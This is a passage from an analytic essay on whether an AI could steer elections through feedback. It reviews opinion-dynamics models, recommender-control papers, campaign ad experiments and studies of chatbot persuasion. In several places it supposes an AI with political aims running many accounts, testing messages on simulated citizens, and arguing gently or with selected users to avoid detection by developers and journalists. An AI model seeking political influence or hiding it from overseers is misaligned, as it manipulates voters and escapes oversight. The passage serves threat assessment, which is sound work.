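With n voters and a cut-off of ε, this takes at most (2n + 1)/ε + 2 periods. At a cut-off of 0.15, the limit is 155 periods for eleven voters and over 13,000 for a thousand. A particular campaign could be much shorter, but one voice among a thousand has very little influence. An AI could have more than one voice by running many accounts.

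Feedback succeeds fully when time is unlimited and partly when it is short. The result also depends on whom the voters listen to. When Hegselmann and colleagues let every voter take account of every other, the computer solved the problem in seconds. With equal weights and evenly spaced opinions, all the voters agree near the middle after one period, whatever the strategist says. In five random cases with different starting opinions and targets, the strategist eventually won all eleven votes in two cases and none in the other three. Under bounded confidence, the best ten-period plans found for the same five cases won between two and nine votes. A campaigner who didn't know which rule real voters follow could not predict the outcome from these simulations.

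### A platform that watches and adjusts

A social media platform can observe its users continually and choose what each of them sees. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models such a platform as a controller. In its equation, a user's opinion responds at every moment to the opinions of the user's contacts, the user's inner belief, the user's opinions on related topics, and the platform's recommendations.

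For one user and one topic, the rate of change is

a · (b − x) + (u − x)

where x is the opinion, b is the inner belief, a is the strength of that belief's pull, and u is the opinion expressed in the recommended content. If the platform keeps u fixed, the user's opinion settles at (a · b + u)/(a + 1). With a belief of 0, a strength of 0.3 and recommendations at 1, it settles at 0.77. The platform is this powerful because the equation gives its recommendations more than three times the pull of the user's own belief. Strengths of about 0.3 are what Mariano and Frasca use in their largest simulation, as an illustration, without estimating them from data.

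The controller has other advantages that no political actor has. It has exact data on each user's opinion on every topic, and on who influences whom and how strongly. It can adjust its recommendations separately for every user and topic, so it avoids the usual obstacles to controlling a network through a few people. Nothing limits how extreme its recommendations can be.

Opinions in this model also settle when the platform does nothing. The model therefore provides little evidence about the hardest part of the argument from chaos, which concerns systems whose deviations grow.

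### When the platform rewards engagement too much

The platform in this model optimizes for engagement, measured by how well recommendations match a user's opinion, and has no political target. Its objective also penalizes extreme opinions, opinions that stray from where they would have settled anyway, and strong recommendations. An actor with political aims could replace that settling point with one it preferred without changing the mathematics much.

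The balance between these terms decides whether the steering is stable. Take a single user whose opinion would settle at 0 without the platform. The platform's cost at any moment is

P · x² − E · x · u + K · u²

where P combines the two penalties on opinions, E is the reward for engagement and K is the penalty for strong recommendations. The recommendation with the lowest cost is u = E · x/(2K), which leaves a cost of

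(P − E²/(4K)) · x²

If P is greater than E²/(4K), extreme opinions raise the cost, so the platform has a reason to moderate them. If P is smaller, the cost falls as the user becomes more extreme. With P and K equal to 1, the switch happens when the engagement reward E is 2. At a reward of 3, the cost is −1.25x². Mariano and Frasca prove that when the first condition holds across a whole network, the best policy keeps opinions stable.

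In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (July 2026), Mariano and Frasca constructed examples of what can go wrong when the condition fails. Their version of the model adds a penalty for recommendations that differ from the user's current opinion, which changes the condition slightly. In one example, the optimal policy shows a user content more than twice as extreme as the user's current opinion. The engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties, so the objective stays at zero while the user's opinions grow more extreme without limit.

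Another example has ten users, all connected to one another. Under the calculated policy, their differences on one topic stay small, but their average opinion on it keeps growing, eventually doubling about every 1.4 units of time. A platform that measured only disagreement between users would not detect this growth.

Sometimes no best policy exists. In a third example, the platform does better the more slowly it lets an opinion fade, but the gain disappears if the opinion never fades. In a fourth, the calculation fails earlier because no constant correction can balance the pull of the users' inner beliefs.

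Real opinions can't grow without limit, so the runaway cases only mean that opinions would leave the range in which the equation makes sense. They are still informative because the controller can observe everything and take any action, so the failure comes entirely from its objective. An AI that used engagement as a stand-in for political influence could do very well by that measure and still lose control of what people believed.

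### Steering with local information

*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines the stable case when the controller can't use all the information at once. It simulates 20 users with opinions on three topics, which makes 60 opinions to steer. The engagement reward is 0.6, and the paper's condition guarantees stability up to about 2.9.

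When the condition holds, the controller can solve the problem in two parts, first calculating the best state for opinions to settle in and then the best way to get there. The ideal controller uses the opinions of the whole network to choose each recommendation. Mariano and Frasca compare it with two controllers that use less information. They divide the users into three groups in a chain, and recommendations for one end can't depend on opinions at the other end.

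All three controllers bring opinions to the same final state by design, because the groups share what they need to calculate that state and the local controllers then receive it as their target. The controllers differ only in how they get there, and the local ones perform somewhat worse along the way. The restriction on the local controllers is also mild. It removes only 96 of the 400 possible links between one user's opinions and another's recommendations, and users in the middle group still get recommendations based on everyone's opinions. The result shows that a controller can work without some information about distant users when it is given the target and an exact model of how opinions change. An outside campaign would lack that model and most of the users' opinions.

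Some related work does not assume that the controller can read opinions directly. Mariano and Frasca describe a recommender by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that relies on users' clicks and still has stability guarantees. A real platform can observe clicks, but the guarantees hold only if users' opinions follow the assumed equation.

### Citizens played by language models

Language models can also simulate the citizens. They can read a message, debate it with one another and report whether their simulated opinions changed, so the researcher needs no equation for opinions. A steerer could test real speeches and posts on this simulated public, thousands of times if necessary, before using any of them on people.

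This replaces an explicit assumption, such as a cut-off of 0.15, with one hidden inside the language model. To check the hidden assumption, researchers would have to give simulated and real people the same message and compare how much each group's opinions change. Matching an opinion poll isn't enough, because a language model might predict what people think today reasonably well while its simulated people are still much too easy to persuade.

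A simulated public wouldn't have to be perfect to help an AI that also monitored the real one. In the earlier example with a growth factor of 1.8, feedback still worked when a lever had between about 45% and 155% of its expected effect. If simulated citizens changed their opinions twice as much as real ones, a lever would have 50% of its expected effect, which is just within that range. A campaign that relied on the same simulation without feedback would achieve only half the effect it had planned. Adding more simulated citizens wouldn't correct the error if they all ran on the same language model, because they would share its biases.

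## Experiments by political campaigns

Political campaigns already test messages on real voters before they pay to broadcast them. A typical test works like this:

1. The campaign makes several advertisements.
2. A testing company shows each one to a random sample of voters. Another sample, the control group, watches an unrelated video, such as a warning about texting while driving.
3. Everyone then rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate.
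4. The campaign compares each group's answers with the control group's and broadcasts the advertisement that raised support most.

Because each person sees a randomly chosen video, the groups are alike on average, and a large difference in their answers must come from the advertisements. This feedback loop lets the campaign choose messages without knowing why they work, which is a smaller task than steering an election. The campaign learns how an advertisement affects people in a survey, but not how the electorate as a whole is moving.

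### What 617 advertisements did

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 advertising experiments that the company Swayable ran for 51 US campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents. The archive includes every test of a video for or against a candidate, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavourable results. But all the campaigns were Democratic or left-leaning, and some of the paper's authors work for Swayable.

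Such tests have become common. In 2022, Swayable tested advertisements in 20 of the 36 closest races for the House of Representatives, compared with 6 of 30 in 2018. The archive also contains 21 tests of presidential advertisements from 2 to 24 October 2020, almost one a day.

The table shows how far an advertisement moved people's stated likelihood of voting for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, after removing the differences that chance would produce. It uses the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

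| Contests | Average effect (points) | Spread between advertisements (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread in advertisements' effects is about half the average effect, so an advertisement is quite often 50% more or less persuasive than average. A campaign that could identify the more persuasive ones would get 50% more persuasion from the same airtime.

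Theories of persuasion are little help in predicting which advertisements will work best. Research assistants rated each advertisement on features that scholars and campaigners consider important, including its tone, its speaker, the emotions it appealed to and its use of facts. Hewitt and colleagues found a consistent pattern across elections in only one of 39 possible cases. Pushier advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 contests, but had no such consistent effect on voting intentions.

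Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the contest. A campaign could not count on even the 39%, because it measures how well the features fit existing results, and features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in similar races in 2020.

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people who work in politics and ordinary citizens could predict which messages would persuade. Across 172 messages on 21 issues, the professionals did no better than the public (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024), and neither group did much better than chance (Cosmos, *No-one is good at judging spin*).

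These results support the reply to the argument from chaos. Nobody could forecast which message would work, but a survey could find out.

### Choosing the best of six

Suppose a campaign makes six advertisements and tests them to find the best one. In races below the presidency in 2020, the average effect of an advertisement was 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a similar race, the campaign could expect 1.2 points if it picked one of the six without testing. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the best of the six would average about 1.83 points, which is 1.27 standard deviations higher.

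A real test won't always find the best one. Suppose 2,500 people see each advertisement and their answers typically vary by 25 points, after allowing for party and other known differences. The typical error in each group's average is then 25/√2,500, or 0.5 points, which is as large as the spread between advertisements. If τ is the spread and s is the error, the advertisement that comes top in the test beats the average by

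1.27 · τ² / √(τ² + s²)

which is about 0.45 points here. The campaign therefore ends up with an advertisement worth about 1.65 points. In the test itself, the winner will appear to be worth about 2.1 points, because the advertisement that comes top has usually been lucky as well as good. A campaign that believed this figure would overestimate its lever by more than a quarter.

Advertisements have far smaller effects outside surveys. People in a survey watch the whole advertisement and answer at once, while television viewers may not be watching, and they vote weeks later. Hewitt and colleagues calculated the difference using an earlier estimate that television advertising in a Senate race wins one net vote for about $200. If it costs about six cents to show an advertisement once to one voter, $200 buys about 3,300 viewings. Each viewing then raises the candidate's share of the vote by about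 0.015 points, since a voter who changes sides alters the lead by two votes. The effect in comparable surveys was 1.51 points, about 100 times as large. Similar calculations for presidential races gave factors between 60 and 130.

Suppose that a million voters each see the campaign's advertisement ten times, and that the effects add up. The average advertisement would win 1,200 of them and the chosen one would win 1,650. Testing would then increase the candidate's lead by 900 votes, or 0.09 percentage points.

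Making and testing extra advertisements is still good value. Hewitt and colleagues assume that each extra advertisement costs $15,000 to make and each respondent costs $2.50. Making five and testing them with 17,500 respondents, including a control group, would then cost about $119,000, or roughly $130 for each vote added to the lead. Airtime for the average advertisement would cost about $250 per vote in this example.

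Hewitt and colleagues simulated the same choice for media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million. The simulated campaigns did best when they spent about 10–13% of the budget on testing. If the advertisements had hardly differed, they would have done best to spend nothing on testing.

The conversion assumes that every advertisement loses the same proportion of its effect between the survey and the election. Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody has tested this, because it would require measuring the effects of many different advertisements in the field. If viewers at home ignore the advertisements that do well in surveys, the campaign's feedback is measuring the wrong thing, and larger samples won't correct the error.

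Even with perfect measurement, a campaign's advertisements have little effect on support. In the earlier invented example, a campaign could move support by 3 points a month and reverse any deviation below 10 points. If the million voters saw their ten advertisements within a month, the chosen advertisement would move support by 0.165 points and the average one by 0.12. At the same growth factor of 1.3, the campaign could reverse deviations of up to 0.55 points with the chosen advertisement and 0.4 with the average one.

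### Elections in which persuasion hardly works

Besides surveys, researchers can use field experiments to measure persuasion. A campaign sends its mail or canvassers to randomly selected voters during a real election, and researchers later compare those voters with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing studies of this and similar kinds with nine they ran with Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to US trade unions.

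"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" gives a best estimate of zero for the effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections. In the existing studies, contact within two months of the election moved support by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded in 800, or one in 175 at the top of that range. New studies made the evidence on face-to-face and telephone contact much more precise, but these methods still did little better.

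An effect of a few hundredths of a point per television viewing is much too small for these experiments to detect, so their results are compatible with it. Only two of the estimates from the last two months before an election concerned television, so there is less evidence about television, the most expensive method, than about any other.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to what voters already know. Near a general election, most people have heard the main arguments and can learn most of what they want to know from the party label. Contact should therefore work better where voters can't rely on party labels. In votes on ballot measures, contact moved support by an average of 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0. The estimate for primaries, in which candidates of the same party compete, was 4.5 points, but with a margin of error from −1.4 to 10.4.

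An AI with ordinary campaign tools would therefore have more influence over a referendum or a party's choice of candidate than over a contest between two parties. Where one party reliably wins the general election, its choice of candidate may also matter more than the general election does.

### How quickly the effects fade

Persuasion also appears to work when a campaign starts early and measures the results immediately. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that tested the same method early and late in a campaign. Three show the pattern most clearly. The figures are changes in support, in percentage points.

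| Method and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | No effect |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio | 6 | 0 | −0.8 |

The late effect of mail has a standard error of 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain it. The effect of the television advertisements for Rick Perry disappeared within a week. Canvassing in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor had a longer-lasting effect. It raised support for the endorsed candidate by 11 points after a week and by an estimated 9 points in the last week of the campaign, although chance could explain the 9-point estimate.

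Fading effects limit how much a campaign can gain by continuing to advertise. If it can add one point of support a week and nine tenths of that disappears by the following week, it can never hold support more than about 1.1 points up, even if it advertises for a year. The argument from chaos raises the opposite difficulty, that a small push grows into something unpredictable.

Fading effects can also mislead a controller that learns by experiment. A campaign that measured a large effect from canvassing in August would plan around it, then find in October that canvassing no longer worked. Advertisements may keep their relative ranking even as their effects shrink. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. An early test may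 therefore help a campaign choose a message, even though it may poorly predict how many votes that message will win.

### Finding the right voters

Feedback can also help a campaign choose its audience. In the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights used a survey to identify voters who agreed with it, then wrote to tell them that the incumbent disagreed. Support for its preferred candidate rose by 3.9 points. The method depended on an unusual situation, in which many of the incumbent's supporters disagreed with him on an important issue and his opponents could identify them individually.

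In 2016, Working America ran early field experiments to find out which kinds of voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those voters. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports that this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, and 9.3 more in another state's Senate race, than choosing voters by the usual mixture of polls, experience and intuition.

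Those would be large gains, but the evidence for them is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. In the final weeks, researchers had to compare changes in opinion between voters the canvassers reached and voters they didn't. Across four such comparisons in two states, canvassing had an average effect of about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about one point. The journal article warns that the positive results could be flukes.

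Microtargeting extends this idea by giving different messages to many small groups, based on characteristics such as age, ideology and moral values. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that targeting people by one characteristic produced as much persuasive advantage as targeting them by several, according to MIT News.

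Messages written by AI have given similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that messages OpenAI's GPT-4 tailored to the reader's characteristics were no more persuasive than its best generic message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports attitude shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one.

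Some researchers disagree. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four studies in which people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. Its simulation suggests that matching could persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But a rating of how persuasive an advertisement seems is much weaker evidence than a change in voting intention, let alone a vote. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, regard the benefits of microtargeting as well established and found that pop-up warnings did not remove them. If the benefits are real, telling people that they are being targeted may be a poor defence.

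Finer targeting may disappoint partly because it leaves less data for each choice. Suppose the campaign with six advertisements divides its respondents into ten groups and chooses an advertisement separately for each. Only 250 people in each group now see each advertisement, so the typical error rises from 0.5 to about 1.6 points, and the expected gain from choosing falls from 0.45 to 0.19 points. Tailoring makes up for this loss only if the best advertisement differs a great deal between groups. A careful analyst would correct for the small samples by giving weight to the overall results, and would then often choose the same advertisement for everyone.

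### More advertisements, and rivals who test them too

An AI could produce advertisements for much less than $15,000 each. With 100 to choose from instead of six, the best would have an effect of about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.8. To look for it, the campaign could test each advertisement on 2,500 people, which would take 250,000 respondents, about half as many as in the Swayable archive, and cost $625,000. The advertisement that scored best would have an effect of about 2.1 points, or 0.021 points per viewing on television. A better-designed test would drop the weakest advertisements early and need fewer people. Simulated voters might reduce the number further if they could rank messages reliably.

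The opposing campaign can run experiments too. If both sides test equally well, most of their gains cancel out, and the main result is that either side would lose ground by stopping. A rival can also learn something from a campaign's tests without paying for them, by seeing which advertisement the campaign broadcasts most.

But the two sides rarely have equal budgets, and testing helps the richer one more. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, testing gained about 1,600 votes for a campaign with $1 million to spend on media and about 15,200 for one with $5 million. If both campaigns test, the richer one's advertising wins about six times as many votes as the poorer one's, compared with five times if neither does.

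## Experiments on persuasion by AI

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can read each reply before it chooses its next argument, so a conversation is a small feedback loop with a delay of a few seconds. If this feedback made persuasion much stronger, an AI could move voters further than a campaign that relies on advertising.

### Conversations and single messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. They received a fixed fee and could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

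Other participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. For both OpenAI's GPT-4o and its GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The difference was 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5.

Feedback may not have caused that gain, because seven replies can hold many more arguments than 200 words. To find out, researchers could show one person's chatbot messages to a second person, in the same order and at the same pace, regardless of what the second person wrote back. Any advantage of the real conversation over this replay would come from adapting to the listener. That advantage might be small, since in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, interactive messages that encouraged people to think harder about an issue were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

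Conversations with chatbots can also change which candidate people prefer. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to the Spokesman-Review, about one US voter in 25 switched to the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland.

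Even one in 25 is far more than the one voter in 800 whom ordinary campaign contact persuaded in the field experiments on general elections. But Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in a study and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign would lack, above all, the attention these participants gave.

### Facts, training and personal details

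Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the conversations persuasive. The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained on earlier results (open-source chatbots) | 2.3 |
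| The same method (commercial chatbots) | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Adapting to the person made surprisingly little difference. The personal information included people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in some tests their age, gender and party, but no way of using it added more than one point. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies that depend on understanding the listener, did worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

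The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Models that make more claims may also differ in other ways, but the correlation held across models, instructions and training methods.

More claims also brought more errors. Overall, the researchers' fact-checking system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, however, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a side effect, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

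Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the best combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and the views of those who started out opposed by 26.5. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. In a public campaign, opponents could expose those errors.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

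*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared chatbots with people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The chatbots moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen survey workers. None of the 275 individual debaters and survey workers had an estimated effect as large as the chatbots' average.

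The chatbots' speed and the length of their replies explain much of this lead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while a chatbot produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead disappeared. The chatbots then made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. They still read every reply and had as many exchanges as before, so any skill they had in adapting gave them no advantage over good human persuaders.

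The test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. It suggests that the lead might shrink in spoken conversation, where 294 words take about two minutes to say. The chatbots' persuasiveness also rose more slowly than the number of claims, with about three times as many claims adding only 4.2 points.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching to try to catch up with the AI. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. People opposing a persuasive AI would therefore probably gain more from using an AI themselves than from studying its methods.

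Listeners were poor at detecting errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### Learning from earlier conversations

The method of choosing replies in the table above adds a second feedback loop, which runs from one conversation to the next. It works like this:

1. Hold thousands of conversations and measure how far each one changes the person's opinion.
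2. Train a model to predict that change from the conversation so far.
3. In a new conversation, have the chatbot write at least 12 possible replies at each turn.
4. Send the reply with the highest predicted effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained their prediction model on 56,283 conversations. When an open-source chatbot small enough to run on a laptop used the model to choose its replies, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial chatbots gained less, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter. An actor without access to the largest models could still benefit from this kind of feedback if it had the data.

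Training chatbots to imitate successful conversations was less useful. The researchers also trained open-source chatbots on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. One possible reason is that successful conversations alone don't show which of their features were missing from the unsuccessful ones.

The researchers in these experiments measured every participant's opinion before and after the conversation. A campaign usually sees only people's replies, and would have to guess whether they had changed their minds. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes an executive of the texting company Vector Political as saying that some people talk to its chatbot for hours. A campaign that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations might have the same problem as the simulated platforms that optimised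 for engagement, and get more conversation without more votes.

### From words to money

The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured real donations to Save the Children. Participants talked to a chatbot or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the chatbot by 21.3 pence.

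This is better evidence than an opinion rating because the money was real, but giving away part of a small bonus is easier than changing a vote or joining a campaign. The chatbot also used a different strategy, focusing on what each donation would achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action. An AI that learned to change opinions might therefore have to learn separately how to get people to act.

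### How long the effects last

The effects of conversations fade, though some of the change remains:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chatbots on election candidates | Over a month | About a third |
| Chatbots against human experts | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first figure comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, and the second from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the contest with human experts, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 after about four and a half months and found no remaining effect from either the chatbot or the canvassers.

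The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If it shrank by 60% every month, only about a ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, but 14% did. This suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest, although the experiments used different models and issues.

An AI could renew the effect by talking to the same person again. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. With monthly conversations, the person's opinion would eventually reach about 17 points above its natural level after each conversation, then fall to about 7 points above it before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which nobody has established. People might tire of the arguments or come to trust the chatbot more.

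### The cost of starting a conversation

All these experiments paid people for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also counts the cost of getting that attention outside a survey.

The research began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. In the second, a chatbot was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three different issues.

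That result may not hold for newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 on Meta's social networks, which produced 55 conversations. A second round, which offered people $1 each, produced 102 conversations for about $264. They compared the results with the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, which supplies paid survey participants, and of unskippable YouTube advertisements.

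| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid conversation through Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Paid conversation through Meta | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid conversation through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

The last column counts people who still support the policy a month later, and Chen and colleagues treat each of them as a vote. They assume that a conversation persuades 5% of people, as in their survey, so an unpaid conversation costs $3.68/0.05, or about $74, per person persuaded. For YouTube, they assume that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect measured in the survey, so each viewing persuades 0.05% of viewers.

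The comparison depends heavily on these unequal assumptions. On these figures, conversations are cheaper than advertising only if they keep at least 48% of their survey effect when the campaign recruits through Prolific, or 74% when it recruits through unpaid advertisements. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the survey participants were, so some loss of effect is likely.

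The 1% figure for advertising may also be too low. It was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues consulted. The median was 14%, at which advertising would cost only about $7 per person persuaded. But Hewitt and colleagues' calculations for television imply a figure close to 1%. Chatbots may therefore be somewhat cheaper than advertising or several times more expensive.

Scale is a more serious limitation. In the second round on Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, inviting a million voters would start about 8,800 conversations and persuade about 440 people. This would cost only about $32,000, but most of the voters would have ignored the invitation, so a campaign with more money would need another way to interest them.

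Persuading 440 people in a million moves support by 0.044 percentage points. In the earlier invented example, showing the average advertisement ten times to a million voters won 1,200 of them. If the campaign invited all the voters within a month and deviations grew by a factor of 1.3, the chatbot could reverse a deviation of at most about 0.15 points. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is.

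### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Campaigns have started to use chatbots on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, inviting them to question a virtual assistant that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied, which is also about 0.9%.

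If the assistant persuaded 5% of them, it won about 500 votes. Taylor won easily, so those votes would not have changed the result. The number of replies can't be used to measure the assistant's effect, because people who reply may already be more interested or sympathetic. The group would have needed a field experiment like those on mail and canvassing to measure that effect.

Other companies report more engagement. Vector Political told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5–10% of people respond. That rate might be higher because some people received several texts. These figures come from the company selling the service, and they don't measure persuasion either.

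Even when a chatbot persuades nobody, the replies it receives can give a campaign feedback on what concerns voters. Javaid reports that chatbots collect this information and campaigns use it to shape later messages. But the replies come mainly from people willing to discuss politics by text, and their concerns may differ from those of the majority who never answer.

Competition for attention could make replies harder to get. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. Jessica Alter, who chairs an organisation that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. An AI that wrote better texts would still have to reach people who had stopped reading political texts.

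California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. The disclosure may discourage some people from replying, but it probably won't make the arguments less persuasive to those who do. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

### Chatbots that people already use

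An AI that people already consult doesn't have to persuade them to start a conversation. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10–15% of Americans said they used chatbots to learn about elections. If 10% of a million voters asked the same chatbot about an issue and it persuaded 5% of them, it would win over 5,000 people, or half a percentage point, without anyone paying to recruit them. That is more than ten times the estimate for the Meta advertisements.

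Whoever controls the chatbot would hold most of this influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A model with political aims of its own might do the same if its developers didn't notice.

The estimate assumes that the chatbot argues as hard as those in the experiments. Arguing that hard with many users would be difficult to hide, because journalists and rival companies could ask it the same questions and publish the answers. A chatbot that argued more gently, or only with selected users, would be harder to detect but would persuade fewer people. People who use several chatbots might also hear opposing arguments, which would cancel out some of the effects.

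## Measurement studies of voters, legislatures, courts and agencies

In the last example, a chatbot that a tenth of voters already used moved support by half a percentage point. An AI steering by feedback would need to know whether this shift had happened before choosing its next move. Its main way of measuring voters is opinion polls, whose errors are usually several times the size of the shift.

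### Polling error

A poll of 800 people usually comes with a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. This margin covers only the error from choosing respondents at random. If that were the only error, 95% of such polls would come within 3.5 points of the result, and the typical error would be about 1.8 points.

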